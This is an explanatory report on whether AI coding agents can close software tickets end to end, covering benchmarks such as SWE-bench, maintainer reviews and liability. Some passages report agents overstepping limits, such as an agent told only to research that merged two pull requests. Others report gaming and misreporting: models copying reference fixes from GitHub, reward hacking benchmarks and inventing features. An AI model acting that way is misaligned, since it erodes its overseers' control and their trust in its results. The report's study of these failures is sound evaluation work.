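# Can AI coding agents close real software tickets in production, and who is liable for the code they write?

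## What it means to close a software ticket end to end

A software ticket is a written request for a change to a program, such as a bug report or a feature request, which a team tracks until someone closes it. Most software companies organize their engineering work this way, and until recently human programmers did nearly all the work needed to close a ticket. AI coding agents now do a growing share. Wang (2026) reports in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that Claude, Anthropic's language model, writes about 90 percent of the code for Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

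*Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of the adoption of coding agents on the code-hosting site GitHub, defines a coding agent as a language model that runs in a loop and can use tools to work toward a given goal. The tools let the model search and read a codebase, edit files, run commands and submit changes. A chatbot, by contrast, returns text that a person must copy into the program and test. Well-known agents include Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot agent, Cursor and Devin.

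Whether an agent can close a ticket depends on what "closed" means. An agent can produce a plausible fix within minutes, but the team may need weeks to learn whether the customer's problem has gone away.

### The life of one ticket

In a hypothetical online shop, the checkout rejects valid discount codes. A customer types "spring10" on a phone and sees a message that the code is not valid. Three more customers complain the same morning, and a support worker opens a ticket with the message, the code and a note that the promotion runs until the end of the month. This is the *report*. Someone must then decide that the ticket deserves attention and assign it.

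*Diagnosis* is the search for the cause. An engineer first reproduces the fault by making it happen on a test copy of the shop, then traces it through the code. Here "SPRING10" works and "spring10" fails. A rewrite of the checkout three weeks earlier had dropped a line that removed stray spaces and capitalized every letter, so the new version compares what the customer types with the stored code character by character. The *code change* puts the line back. Engineers call the edited lines a patch, or a diff.

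*Tests* are small programs that run the code on known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. The engineer adds a test for lower-case codes and runs the older tests to see whether the patch broke anything else. A server repeats these checks on every proposed change, which is called continuous integration (CI).

The engineer then opens a pull request, a proposed set of code changes, for *review*. A maintainer, who can accept or refuse changes, reads it and may ask for revisions. The maintainer then *merges* accepted changes into the main codebase. *Deployment* moves the new version into production, the live system that users depend on. Many companies do this gradually with a feature flag, a switch that turns a piece of code on for only some users. Finally, the team *monitors* error rates, complaints and sales. If something goes wrong, the team can revert the change (undo it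 in the codebase) or roll production back to the previous version.

The Claude Code team keeps all of these stages but has automated most of them. In the sequence Wang describes, Claude runs the tests before the pull request exists, and another agent that hasn't seen the earlier work reviews the diff. Then CI, an AI code review and a separate security review can each block the merge. A classifier decides, based on the change's risk, whether zero, one or two people must approve it. A merge queue reruns the checks on the latest version of the codebase. Anthropic's employees use the result before the public does, and the author and an on-call engineer monitor the release.

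### How an agent works through it

Within each stage, the agent repeats a short cycle: read, plan, edit, run, observe and, when ready, submit. On the discount ticket, the agent would search the codebase for the error message and read the function that produces it. It would then form a plan, edit the function and run a test. The test output becomes part of the model's input for the next cycle.

Researchers who test coding agents often publish the instructions they give them, which describe the cycle in some detail. *Change2Task* (2026), which turns past changes in real codebases into exercises for agents, tells the agent to reproduce or locate the behavior and inspect the chain of function calls behind it before editing. It then tells the agent to make the smallest complete change, run narrow checks before broad ones, and review its own diff for accidental edits. *An Empirical Study of Harness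 Design for Coding Agents* (2026), which studies the programs that pass a model's commands to the computer and return the results, gives similar instructions. It also forbids the agent to claim that a test passed unless it ran the test. This rule matters because the agent's closing summary is generated text, and only the command log shows what ran.

The loop ends when the model outputs that the task is complete. *Agentic Much?* notes that some agents then notify the user and stop, while others open a pull request. In both cases, the model determines when to stop, and it may be wrong about the fault.

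After submission, the cycle can start again on new material. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) describes an agent that opens a pull request, asks for a review and revises its work when someone with write access to the codebase addresses the agent in a comment. Osmani (2026), in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, gives an agent the small jobs that pile up at this point: failed checks, reviewers' comments, and conflicts with changes colleagues have since merged. In production, the material would be error logs and alerts, and the tools might include the feature flags and the rollback command. The cycle is the same, but a wrong command in production affects customers rather than just wasting a few minutes on a test copy.

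### Five senses of "closed"

People who call a ticket closed may mean any of the following:

1. A patch exists.
2. The patch passes the tests.
3. A maintainer accepts the patch.
4. The patch runs in production.
5. The fault stays fixed and nothing else breaks.

An agent can satisfy any of the first four and fail at the next. Suppose it restores the missing line in the discount ticket, but puts it in a function that also reads gift-card numbers, which the shop stores with spaces. The agent has produced a patch, but the gift-card tests fail. *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) describes a similar case in Azure/CloudShell, a Microsoft project. An agent proposed a reasonable-looking fix for mismatched software versions and pushed several more commits in response to reviewers. The checks kept failing, and a maintainer closed the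 pull request without merging it.

Passing the tests doesn't prove that the agent fixed the problem. The agent might correct the customer's typing in the shop's web page but leave the server unchanged. Every test would pass because they all go through the web page, but the shop's phone app connects directly to the server and would still reject the codes. A maintainer who knows about the app would refuse the change. A test can also pass by chance. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026), a study of twelve weeks of agent-driven work at a London fintech startup, describes an engineer rerunning a test from an agent-built pull request. The test failed in three of five runs on the engineer's machine, although the official check had passed.

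A patch may not reach users even after a maintainer merges it. If the discount fix ships behind a feature flag and nobody turns the flag on, customers still see the error although the ticket is marked "closed".

In the costliest case, the agent puts the line back in the right place, the tests pass, a maintainer approves the five-line change, and "spring10" works again. But since the rewrite, the marketing team has started issuing case-sensitive referral codes. The code "kT4m" gives 10 percent off, while "KT4M", which is reserved for staff, gives 50. The restored line capitalizes every letter, so the checkout treats both as the staff code. No error message appears and no customer complains, so the shop loses money until someone in accounting notices.

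Agents' real failures are similarly spread out. Alam and colleagues examined a random sample of 326 bug-fix pull requests that involved agents and that projects had closed without merging. The data date from 2025, so the proportions may not hold for current agents. Fifty-nine of the pull requests failed tests, 50 contained a wrong or incomplete fix, maintainers turned down 16 after rounds of revision, and 10 failed at deployment. In the largest group, 72, the agent did not close the ticket because another pull request had already fixed the bug, which was unrelated to the quality of the agent's code.

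The fifth sense is also the hardest to measure, because it has no natural end date and no test can establish that nothing else broke. Companies therefore count reverts, rollbacks and incidents. Honeycomb, a software company whose engineers roughly doubled their daily merges as agents took over more of the coding, found that incidents rose about in line with the number of changes. Such counts are useful, but they include only the faults that someone noticed, so the referral-code error would not appear in them while it went unseen. Merges don't measure later faults either. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) points out that acceptance does not show that an agent's change matches a human's in quality, and it studies later defects separately.

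### Degrees of autonomy

How much an agent does without a person is separate from how far it gets in closing a ticket. The degree of autonomy depends on who picks the ticket, who reviews the change, who merges it, and who can act on production.

| Degree | Picks the ticket | Reviews | Merges | Acts on production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted | A person | The person who applies each edit | A person | People |
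| Delegated | A person | A person | A person | People |
| Gated by policy | A person | Software for low-risk changes, a person for the rest | Software, once it has the required approvals | Release software, with people on call |
| Unattended | An agent | Agents, with human audits afterwards | An agent | An agent, within limits that people set |

In 2025 most open-source work with agents fell in the upper half of this table. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) reconstructs the histories of 29,585 pull requests, nearly all from that year. Agents made the first commit in at least 96 percent of the pull requests involving Cursor, Devin and Copilot, though a person may well have chosen the task. People did almost all the merging. Automation merged a change with no recorded review in only 21 cases (0.07 percent), and even then it may have been following rules a person had set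 up in advance.

AI reviewers can now approve some code changes. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* still described approval as "a human call". In September, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that Copilot's approval could count toward the number of approvals a codebase requires. The feature is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a similar arrangement, in which a policy file sets how many people must approve a change to each part of the codebase and where Claude may approve.

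*58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, from the web-hosting company Vercel, describes an example of policy-gated work. A language model sorts pull requests by risk, and an agent approves and merges the low-risk ones. Changes to payments, authentication or security always need human review, so a discount-code fix would probably need it too.

*Soei* (2026) proposes a five-level scale that runs from suggesting code to merging and deploying it within a policy. At the top level, people only set the policy and review the audit. *The AI Codebase Maturity Model* (2026) goes further and has the system find its own work. In the invented shop, monitoring software would detect a jump in rejected codes and open the ticket. Agents would then fix the fault, merge the change and roll it back if it failed, perhaps before any customer wrote in.

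Readers cannot always tell from a company's written rules which degree it is operating at. At the startup in Manji's study, every merge into the main codebase during a two-week period had an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of the 263 merges, the only valid approval was submitted by an agent through the technical lead's account, and no record shows whether the lead or the agent made the decision. On another occasion, an agent explicitly told to research and take no action merged two pull requests. The permissions of the account an agent uses determine what it can do, and instructions alone are a poor substitute for limiting those permissions.

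Developers seem to be aware of this. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers asked for limits on what the agent may do, a clear view of what it is doing, or a way to undo what it has done in 59 percent of responses about granting agents more autonomy. Undoing has limits, though. The shop can revert the discount patch in a minute but cannot easily recover the staff discounts it has already given away.

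### What "end to end" requires

A ticket is closed end to end when the fault stays fixed in production and nothing else breaks. Merging a pull request is not enough, because the customer's code may still fail.

How much autonomy to require is more debatable, but delegated work is a sensible minimum. A person may pick the ticket and approve or refuse the result, but the agent has to find the cause, write the fix, and deal with failed checks and review comments. Ruling out human approval would hold agents to a stricter standard than human engineers, whose changes also commonly need a colleague's approval. It would also measure company policy as much as ability, since a company like Vercel keeps a person involved in payment changes however well the agent performs.

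Credit for closing a ticket is hard to assign when a reviewer helps. If a maintainer comments that the phone app bypasses the web page and the check belongs on the server, the agent may well write the right code on its next pass, but the maintainer diagnosed the problem, so the ticket is joint work. The claim that an agent can close tickets unattended, with no person involved in the merge or the release, is stronger and needs its own evidence.

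Liability, a legal duty to compensate someone for a loss, depends on these stages because different parties control them. A tool vendor supplies the agent, an engineer hands over the ticket, a maintainer approves the change, and the deploying company releases it to customers. A faulty patch that nobody merges wastes a reviewer's time, but if it reaches production, it can cost other people money. Who pays will depend largely on who could have stopped the patch and at which stage.

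## What passing a benchmark's hidden tests shows

Most published figures on coding agents come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that software can grade. The best known is SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects. An agent gets credit for a task when its patch passes tests the agent never sees, which is the second sense of "closed". How well a score predicts an agent's performance on a company's own tickets depends on where those tests came from and what they check.

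### How a resolved issue becomes a task

To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They selected merged pull requests that resolved an issue (GitHub's word for a ticket) and changed the project's test files. They then ran each one's new tests on the code before and after the fix, and kept the pull request only if at least one test went from failing to passing. These filters left 2,294 tasks.

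The agent receives the issue's text and the old codebase. When it finishes, software applies its patch and runs two sets of hidden tests. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass once the original fix is in place, so they check for the requested change. *Pass-to-pass* tests pass before and after the fix, so they catch damage to features that already worked. The patch must pass every test in both sets. For the discount ticket, the test that enters "spring10" would be fail-to-pass, and the gift-card tests would be pass-to-pass.

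Claude 2, the best model in 2023, solved 1.96 percent of the tasks, but some were close to impossible. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes one from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had reported that the library ignored a setting called "copy". To pass the hidden test, the agent's code had to warn that the setting was obsolete, in the exact words the developers had chosen in a discussion the agent could not read.

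To remove such cases, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 for vagueness and for tests that would reject valid solutions. A task was removed if any developer gave it a 2 or 3 on either count, which eliminated 68.3 percent of them. OpenAI drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the remainder, and this benchmark was the standard measure of coding ability for the next year and a half. Its tasks are small. The developers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of them and more than an hour for only 45. GPT-4o's score rose from 16 percent on the original set to 33.2 percent on Verified. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the increase did not come only from selecting easier tasks.

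### Demonstrations, benchmarks and live tickets

A benchmark sits between two other ways of judging an agent, the vendor's demonstration and the live ticket.

| | Vendor's demonstration | Curated benchmark | Live ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the task | The vendor | Researchers | Users and the team |
| Does a solution exist? | Usually | Always | Nobody knows yet |
| Who judges the result | The vendor | Hidden tests | Reviewers, then users |
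| What goes uncounted | Failed attempts | Whatever the tests don't check | Faults that nobody notices |

The startup Cognition launched its coding agent Devin in March 2024 with a set of videos. In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, Wu (2024) showed the agent fixing bugs in an open-source project and doing a paid job from the freelance site Upwork. Cognition had chosen the examples, so the videos did not show how often such attempts succeed. According to TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks*, the software developer Carl Brown argued that April that Devin had not completed the job advertised in the Upwork video.

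The launch also came with a benchmark score, which was more informative because it counted failures. In Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), the agent solved 79 of 570 randomly chosen tasks, or 13.86 percent, with up to 45 minutes per task and no human help. Cognition noticed that one task's test required an error message whose wording appeared nowhere in the issue, and concluded that no system could get a perfect score without seeing the tests.

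Then engineers tried Devin on their own work. In *Testing Devin* (2024), Devin fully completed only the simplest of ten tasks on a chat application at the company Liquid AI. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025) reports 3 successes, 14 failures and 3 inconclusive results from 20 tasks that a team at Answer.AI tried over a month. Some of the 20 were research questions or new programs rather than tickets. The two success rates, 10 and 15 percent, fall on either side of the benchmark score, but with so few tasks that may well be luck. The Answer.AI team was more troubled by being unable to predict which tasks would succeed than by the number of failures.

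In one of the 20 tasks, the team asked Devin to put several applications into a single deployment on Railway, a hosting service that does not allow this. Devin spent more than a day on it and made up features that did not exist. SWE-bench cannot contain an impossible task like this, because a maintainer has already merged a solution to every problem in it. It also cannot easily contain a ticket that a colleague is about to fix, although duplicated work was the largest group among the unmerged pull requests that Alam and colleagues examined. Devin's failures are two years old and are weak evidence about today's agents, but benchmarks built from merged fixes still leave out these kinds of tasks.

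### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 the best score on Verified was 80.9 percent, up only six points in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) examined whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. The company had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that o3, one of its older models, had not solved consistently in 64 runs per task. They found material flaws in 59.4 percent. In 35.5 percent of the 138, the tests required implementation details that the issue never specified. In another 18.8 percent, they checked for features that the issue didn't mention. A further 5.1 percent had assorted other problems.

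The auditors picked tasks that a model had trouble with, so the 59.4 percent does not describe the whole benchmark. They found 82 flawed tasks, which is 16.4 percent of the benchmark's 500, but they left 362 tasks unchecked. The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the tasks were flawed. If none of the 82 could be passed from the issue alone, the highest fair score would be 83.6 percent, less than three points above the record at the time.

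The tests for the task pylint-4551 are too narrow. Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, includes a program that draws diagrams of other programs' structure. A user filed an issue saying that the diagrams ignored type hints, the notes programmers add to specify what type a value should be, such as text. The developer who fixed this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that function by name, but the issue doesn't mention it. An agent that corrects the diagrams but gives its helper another name will fail, because the test file stops with an import error before checking any diagrams.

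The hidden tests for sympy-18199 check more than the issue asks for. SymPy is an algebra library, and its function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers *x* such that *xⁿ* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. When *p* divides *a*, *x* = 0 is a solution, but the function omits it, and the agent is asked to fix this. The original pull request also resolved two other issues, and its additions included support for non-prime *p*. The tests cover all three issues, but the agent sees only the first. In OpenAI's runs, models often made the requested fix correctly and then failed tests for the other work. A human reviewer could have asked for that work in a comment.

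Contamination, a model's exposure in training to the tasks or their solutions, can turn such failures into passes. The hidden tests of django-14725, a task from the web framework Django, require a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 passed, and its written reasoning included the fact that Django had added a parameter of this name in about version 4.1 and a prediction that hidden tests would check for it. The parameter was in Django's public release notes, but a programmer who had never read them could have written equally good code and failed. The task was one of 31 that GPT-5.2 passed although OpenAI considered them almost impossible.

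The company then tested for memorization directly. It used GPT-5 to question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task to elicit details missing from the prompts. All three could reproduce the gold patch or exact passages of the issue for some tasks. Given only a task number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the description of a bug in Django's username check, along with the corrected pattern and its line numbers.

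In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the codebases in Verified to estimate how many points memory adds to a model's score. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions throughout (`QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reordered the code and rewrote the parts near the bug, without changing what the program does. Scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points across four models. The disguise might simply have made the work harder, so they repeated the experiment on tasks newer than the models. The agents needed more steps on those tasks, but their success rate held up, so memory is the likelier explanation for the drop on Verified. Three of the four models were light, inexpensive versions, and the effect on the strongest models could be larger or smaller.

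OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and told other developers to use a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

### SWE-Bench Pro and its broken tasks

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) designed *SWE-Bench Pro* with these problems in mind. To limit contamination, they took the 731 public tasks from 11 projects whose licenses make the code legally awkward to use in commercial training. The changes are larger, averaging 107 lines across about four files. People rewrote each issue, added a list of requirements and, where necessary, named the functions that the tests expect, which should prevent failures like the pylint one. In doing so, they also did part of the engineer's job in advance. The customer who reports that "spring10" doesn't work will not supply a list of requirements, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks can be underspecified.

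Another 276 tasks use private code bought from startups. GPT-5 solved 41.8 percent of the public tasks but 15.7 percent of the private ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7 percent and 9.1 percent. Both models are now old. They may have memorized the public code, the private code may be harder to work with, or both.

Scores on the public tasks then rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026). (The starting point is debatable, since Deng and colleagues list Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 43.6 percent.) OpenAI also reported a second audit, in which an automated filter marked 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated those tasks, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. Five engineers separately reviewed each suspicious task and counted 249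 as broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30 percent and withdrew the recommendation it had made five months earlier. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Taken together, the 80.3 percent and the 30 percent imply that models were passing broken tasks. Suppose an agent solves every sound task. That earns it 70 points, and the rest of its score must come from elsewhere:

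80.3 − (100 − 30) = 10.3

At least 10.3 points of the agent's score, or about 75 tasks, therefore come from passes on broken tasks. The actual number is one task higher for each sound task the agent fails. The minimum is 7.7 points using the lower count of broken tasks and 14.4 using the engineers' count.

An agent can pass a broken task because "broken" means that the grade does not reliably show whether the code is right. Some tests check too little, so an incomplete fix passes. The engineers named weak tests as the main flaw in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, but their count of broken tasks implies that at least 14.4 percentage points of passes came from broken tasks. At least 5 of those points must therefore have come from tasks whose tests were too strict or whose instructions were vague or misleading. An agent can pass such a task by inferring the name the tests expect from the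 project's conventions or by reproducing it from training data.

An agent can also pass hidden tests by looking up the answer. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that one leading model with internet access had copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks, a loss worth more than 15 points. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) reports a similar effect for Claude Opus 4.8, whose score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent when it could no longer look up known fixes. Finding an existing fix is often good engineering, but most live tickets don't have one on a public website.

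### Errors in both directions

Benchmark scores can be too low or too high, because strict tests reject good code and weak tests accept bad code. Researchers have measured both effects by repairing the tasks.

Dan and colleagues, one of whom had worked on the original SWE-Bench Pro, repaired 391 of the benchmark's 731 tasks and discarded 89. In about half of these 480 cases, the main defect was in the grading software or the test environment rather than in the instructions. One repaired task asks for a program that lists the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name is unreadable, the hidden test requires the name "Sample", but agents that followed the instructions reported "Sample.app". No agent had solved the task before the repair, which added a phrase saying to remove the ".app" ending. All five systems tested then passed. To check that a rewritten instruction was sufficient,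 a second engineer who had never seen the original solved the task from the text alone.

The opposite error, passing a wrong patch, is harder to find because the patch looks like a success. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write plausible but faulty versions of the gold patches for Verified, then write new tests to catch those that passed the original tests. They ran the stronger tests on 11,041 patches from the 30 best agents on the leaderboard, all of which had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.78 percent). The top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, dropping it to fifth place.

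One of their examples, django-10973, concerns how Django gives a database password to another program. The password has to be text. The gold patch converts it to text, but 25 of the agents' patches do not. Those patches pass the original test because its only password, "secret", is already text, but they fail when a test uses a number. It is debatable whether they are wrong, because the issue does not mention numeric passwords and a strict reader could call the new test too broad, as in the SymPy case. The true share of bad patches may therefore be somewhat below one in five. Cognition had presented the same task as one of Devin's successes in 2024, but the original test could not have shown whether Devin's patch handled a numeric password.

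*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) also found incorrect patches among those that pass all of the developers' tests. Of the patches that were certainly incorrect, 36.4 percent were wrong because the agent had added extra changes in behavior. Tests written for one fix are unlikely to catch such changes, because the developer had no reason to anticipate them. The restored line in the discount ticket, which turns "kT4m" into a staff code, would pass the tests for the same reason.

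A repaired benchmark can still have weak tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found that deliberately wrong patches could still pass on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, though this doesn't show that ordinary agents exploit the weakness. No fixed adjustment can correct published scores, because the two kinds of error vary with the benchmark, the model and what the agent can access while it works.

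### What a high score still establishes

Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of the 642 tasks in the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, or 99.4 percent. Dan and colleagues cut off internet access during the runs and graded each patch in a fresh copy of the environment, so agents could not look up the fix or tamper with the grading. The remaining weak tests could account for some of the passes, but the score is still good evidence that a leading agent, given a precise written specification, can nearly always find the right place in a large codebase, write code that meets the specification, and keep the existing tests passing. In 2023, the best model solved about 2 percent of the tasks on an easier benchmark.

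The fixes in that benchmark were public before the models existed, however, so memory may have helped. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, avoided this by having engineers write 100 new tickets for codebases they knew well, with solutions that nobody had published. The tickets have a median length of 148 words, and the median solution changes 471 lines. Graders give partial credit, and some of them also enforce conditions that a maintainer would insist on, such as leaving the project's own tests alone. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an average score of 67.3 percent, but only 26.6 percent of its runs were fully correct. Three models appear in both studies:

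| Model | Repaired SWE-Bench Pro: tasks solved | ExpertCrowd-SWE: average score | ExpertCrowd-SWE: runs fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 46.5% | 8.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 63.7% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 40.0% | 3.8% |

The gap overstates the role of memory because the two studies differ in other ways. Vrdoljak and colleagues chose their final tasks because they were hard for current models, their tasks require much larger changes, and the two studies ran the models with different tools and settings. Neither the lower nor the higher figures estimate success on ordinary tickets. The lower figures do show that agents can do more than recite old fixes, because GPT-6 Astra produced a fully correct solution in almost a quarter of its runs on changes that did not exist anywhere in public. They also show that near-perfect results on precise specifications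 don't carry over to short tickets for large changes.

A company can reasonably expect an agent to succeed on a ticket that resembles a benchmark task, where the desired behavior is clearly described, the change is moderate in size and good tests already exist. The company still has to decide whether the patch is right without hidden tests, which exist only for problems that someone has already solved. Usually a maintainer makes that decision, and maintainers look for more than passing tests. METR's maintainer study and the FrontierCode benchmark were designed to measure the difference between passing tests and meeting maintainers' standards.

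## Whether a maintainer would accept the code

A patch is mergeable when a maintainer would accept it into the main codebase. Correctness is only part of that judgment. Suppose an agent fixes the discount ticket by writing new clean-up code in the checkout, although every other page calls an existing function that does the same job. The agent also reformats 30 unrelated files and adds no test. "spring10" works and the hidden tests pass, but many maintainers would send the patch back. Anyone who later changes how the shop handles codes would have to know about both copies, and the reformatting makes it hard to see what else the patch changed.

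Acceptance doesn't guarantee correctness either, since a maintainer approved the patch that gave away staff discounts. Maintainers read a diff and predict whether the code works and how hard it will be to maintain. They can be wrong about both, and they disagree with one another, so a study of whether maintainers would merge code has to rely on judgments that are less consistent than test results.

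### METR's blind review

METR, a research organization that measures what AI models can do, published a direct comparison of hidden-test results with maintainers' judgments in March 2026. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests that agents had written for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. The pull requests came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (second half of 2025).

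The main comparison covers only patches that passed the hidden tests. METR assumed that maintainers would refuse the rest, and a small check supported this. Maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it stood when the issue was open. The maintainers reviewed it on GitHub, much as they would any other pull request. They accepted it or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written it, though some patches may have had a recognizable style. The projects' automated checks don't run on such old versions, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed tests. METR had not prompted the agents to write proper tests, so it also told the maintainers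 to overlook missing ones, which worked in the agents' favor.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 gold patches, the human-written changes that the projects had merged, mixed in with the agents' patches. They accepted 68 percent of the gold patches, so a single rejection is weak evidence that a patch is bad. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. An agent whose patches are accepted on 34 percent of tasks gets an adjusted rate of 50 percent, meaning its patches are accepted half as often as the gold patches. The test scores need no adjustment because every gold patch passes the hidden tests.

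After the adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test score. Before it, the gap was 34.9 points. Together these figures imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58 percent of tasks and won acceptance on about 23 percent:

58 − 23 = 35 points before the adjustment

58 − (23 ÷ 0.68) ≈ 24 points after it

The gap appeared in all three projects, but its size is uncertain. The adjustment is based on only 47 gold patches, so the true acceptance rate for gold patches could plausibly be anywhere from 54 to 80 percent, which would put the gap between about 15 and 29 points. METR's margins of error do not include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognized old changes to their own projects and judged them more leniently, which would make the agents look worse by comparison. The gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1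 for pytest, but the Sphinx and pytest figures each depend on one person's standards.

### Why the maintainers refused

The maintainers sorted their refusals by main reason. Some patches did not fix the issue or had bugs, some broke other code, and some worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. All of these patches had passed the tests, so the tests had missed the faults in the first two groups. Yu and colleagues found the same weakness by writing stronger tests.

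Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without fixing the issue. They accepted Claude Opus 4's patches only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, although many of the rejections were now for code quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality, where GPT-5 was considerably weaker than Anthropic's models.

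METR also estimated the task length, in human working time, at which a model has a one-half chance of success. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant acceptance by maintainers. Both figures are rough because the benchmark contains few long tasks. There is weaker evidence that acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year. When METR counted only models that held the record at their release, that difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

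These results come from models that are now more than a year old, working on small fixes that averaged about 17 changed lines. Each agent had one attempt and could not respond to a reviewer. METR thought better instructions could solve many of the quality problems, and it did not conclude that agents were incapable of passing review.

### How FrontierCode grades a patch

Hiring maintainers to review every new model's work would be slow and expensive, so FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind Devin, has them write down their standards in advance for software to apply. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 open-source developers built from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. The agent receives a short task description, about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, along with the project's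 guidelines on testing, formatting and style.

Each task has a list of criteria, which the task's author marks as *blockers* or *non-blockers*. Blockers cover faults that would make the maintainer refuse the patch, such as wrong behavior, poor performance or edits outside the task's scope. Non-blockers cover matters like readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, however readable it is. Any other patch earns the combined weight of the criteria it meets. If the blockers on the discount ticket carried 80 points and two non-blockers carried 10 each, a patch that failed only one non-blocker would score 90.

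| What the maintainer wants to know | How FrontierCode checks it | Example from the discount ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Does the patch solve the problem? | Hidden tests | "spring10" gives the discount |
| Does everything else still work? | The project's own build, style and test commands | The gift-card tests pass |
| Do the agent's tests catch the bug? | Runs them on the unfixed code, where they must fail | A test of "spring10" fails on the old checkout |
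| Does the patch stay within its task? | Limits on files and lines, sometimes with a language model's judgment | Only checkout files change |
| Does it follow the project's conventions? | A language model compares the diff with a written criterion | The patch calls the existing clean-up function |

Running the agent's tests on the unfixed code exposes those that pass even with the bug present. For example, an agent might add a test that enters "SPRING10", which worked all along. That test would pass before and after the fix, so FrontierCode would reject it. Failing on the unfixed code is only a minimum requirement, though, because a test can fail for a trivial reason, such as calling a function that the patch introduces.

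FrontierCode also corrects for tests that are too strict, like the pylint test that required a helper named `get_annotation`. For complex tasks, a language model edits the hidden tests or the application code to fit the names and wording the agent chose, and the tests then run as usual. This lets the benchmark accept many solutions, but a model that edits too freely could let a wrong one pass.

To find such errors, each task's author tries to pass with a deliberately wrong or lazy solution, then writes a valid alternative to check that it passes. The author also writes four solutions of varying quality to check that the scores distinguish them. Devin looks for loopholes, and a Cognition researcher reviews every task. By Cognition's own measurement, FrontierCode's false positive rate is 81 percent lower than SWE-Bench Pro's.

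### The LOG_WARNING refusal

One of the tasks comes from jsonschema, a project written in C++. The maintainer wants a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that adds the prefix "warning:" to a message and prints it to standard error, the channel that programs use for reporting problems. The agent has to write the function and use it for every warning in the codebase. Some warnings run over several lines, and the maintainer wants all of the lines to go through the function, as in this invented example:

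```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option deletes old files.\n"
              << "Make a backup first.\n";
```

Lu and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through the function and printed the rest directly:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option deletes old files.\n";
std::cerr << "Make a backup first.\n";
```

Users see the same text either way, because `LOG_WARNING()` currently prints to standard error, as `std::cerr` does. But the criterion is a blocker, so the patch scores zero.

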